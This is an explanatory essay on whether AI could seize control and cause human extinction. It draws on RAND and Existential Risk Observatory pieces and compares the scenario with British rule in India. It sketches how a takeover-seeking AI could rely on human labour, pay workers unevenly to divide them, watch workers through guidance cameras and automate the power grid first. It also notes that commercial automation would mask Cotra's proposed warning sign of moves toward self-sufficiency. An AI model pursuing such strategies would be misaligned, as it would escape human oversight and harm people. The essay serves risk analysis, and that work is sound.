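An AI system would need to keep itself running without people to survive human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's research on the subject, lists this self-sufficiency in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* as one of four things an AI would need to wipe people out. The others are the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it is doing.

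An AI system would not have to be self-sufficient before it took control, though. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that a system people could no longer overrule would not need to hurry, and could spend decades using human labour to build a replacement for that labour. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work.

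British rule in India shows how long such an arrangement can last. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior officials, nearly all of them British, governed almost 300 million people. Indians collected the taxes, ran the trains and made up most of the army. The government paid them, let cooperative princes keep their titles and much of their income, and used force against people who resisted.

In 1857, most of the Bengal army rebelled. Britain won partly because its other two Indian armies mostly stayed loyal and many soldiers from Punjab fought on its side. Afterwards, Britain increased the British share of the troops from about one in six to about one in three, and kept nearly all the artillery, the weapons most useful for defeating another rebellion, in British hands. It still needed Indian labour, but it had made a joint refusal less likely.

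Mohandas Gandhi argued in 1909 that Britain held India only because Indians cooperated, and in 1920 he called on them to stop. Many left British-run schools and courts, but most soldiers and police stayed at their posts. British rule lasted until 1947. By then a world war had weakened Britain, and a mutiny in the Indian navy had given it reason to doubt it could still rely on Indian forces.

Emerson's rule that one side's power equals the other side's dependence fits this history only if Indians are treated as a group. Britain depended on them collectively but on hardly any individual, so a clerk who resigned alone achieved nothing. An AI system that needed ten million workers could be in the same position. It could pay some workers better than others and turn groups against each other.

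An AI directing human workers could also watch each of them through the camera it used to guide their hands, which British officials could not do. But a week-long railway strike did not threaten the officials' lives, whereas AI systems stop running when they lose electricity. A few thousand people who run the grid could therefore have more power over AI systems than millions of miners, whose absence might take months to affect the supply of chips.

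AI systems trying to secure their position would have good reason to automate the power grid first. Cotra suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency as a possible sign that an AI system is trying to take over, but companies have ordinary commercial reasons to take many of the same steps. Samsung, for example, would avoid strikes at factories that had no workers.
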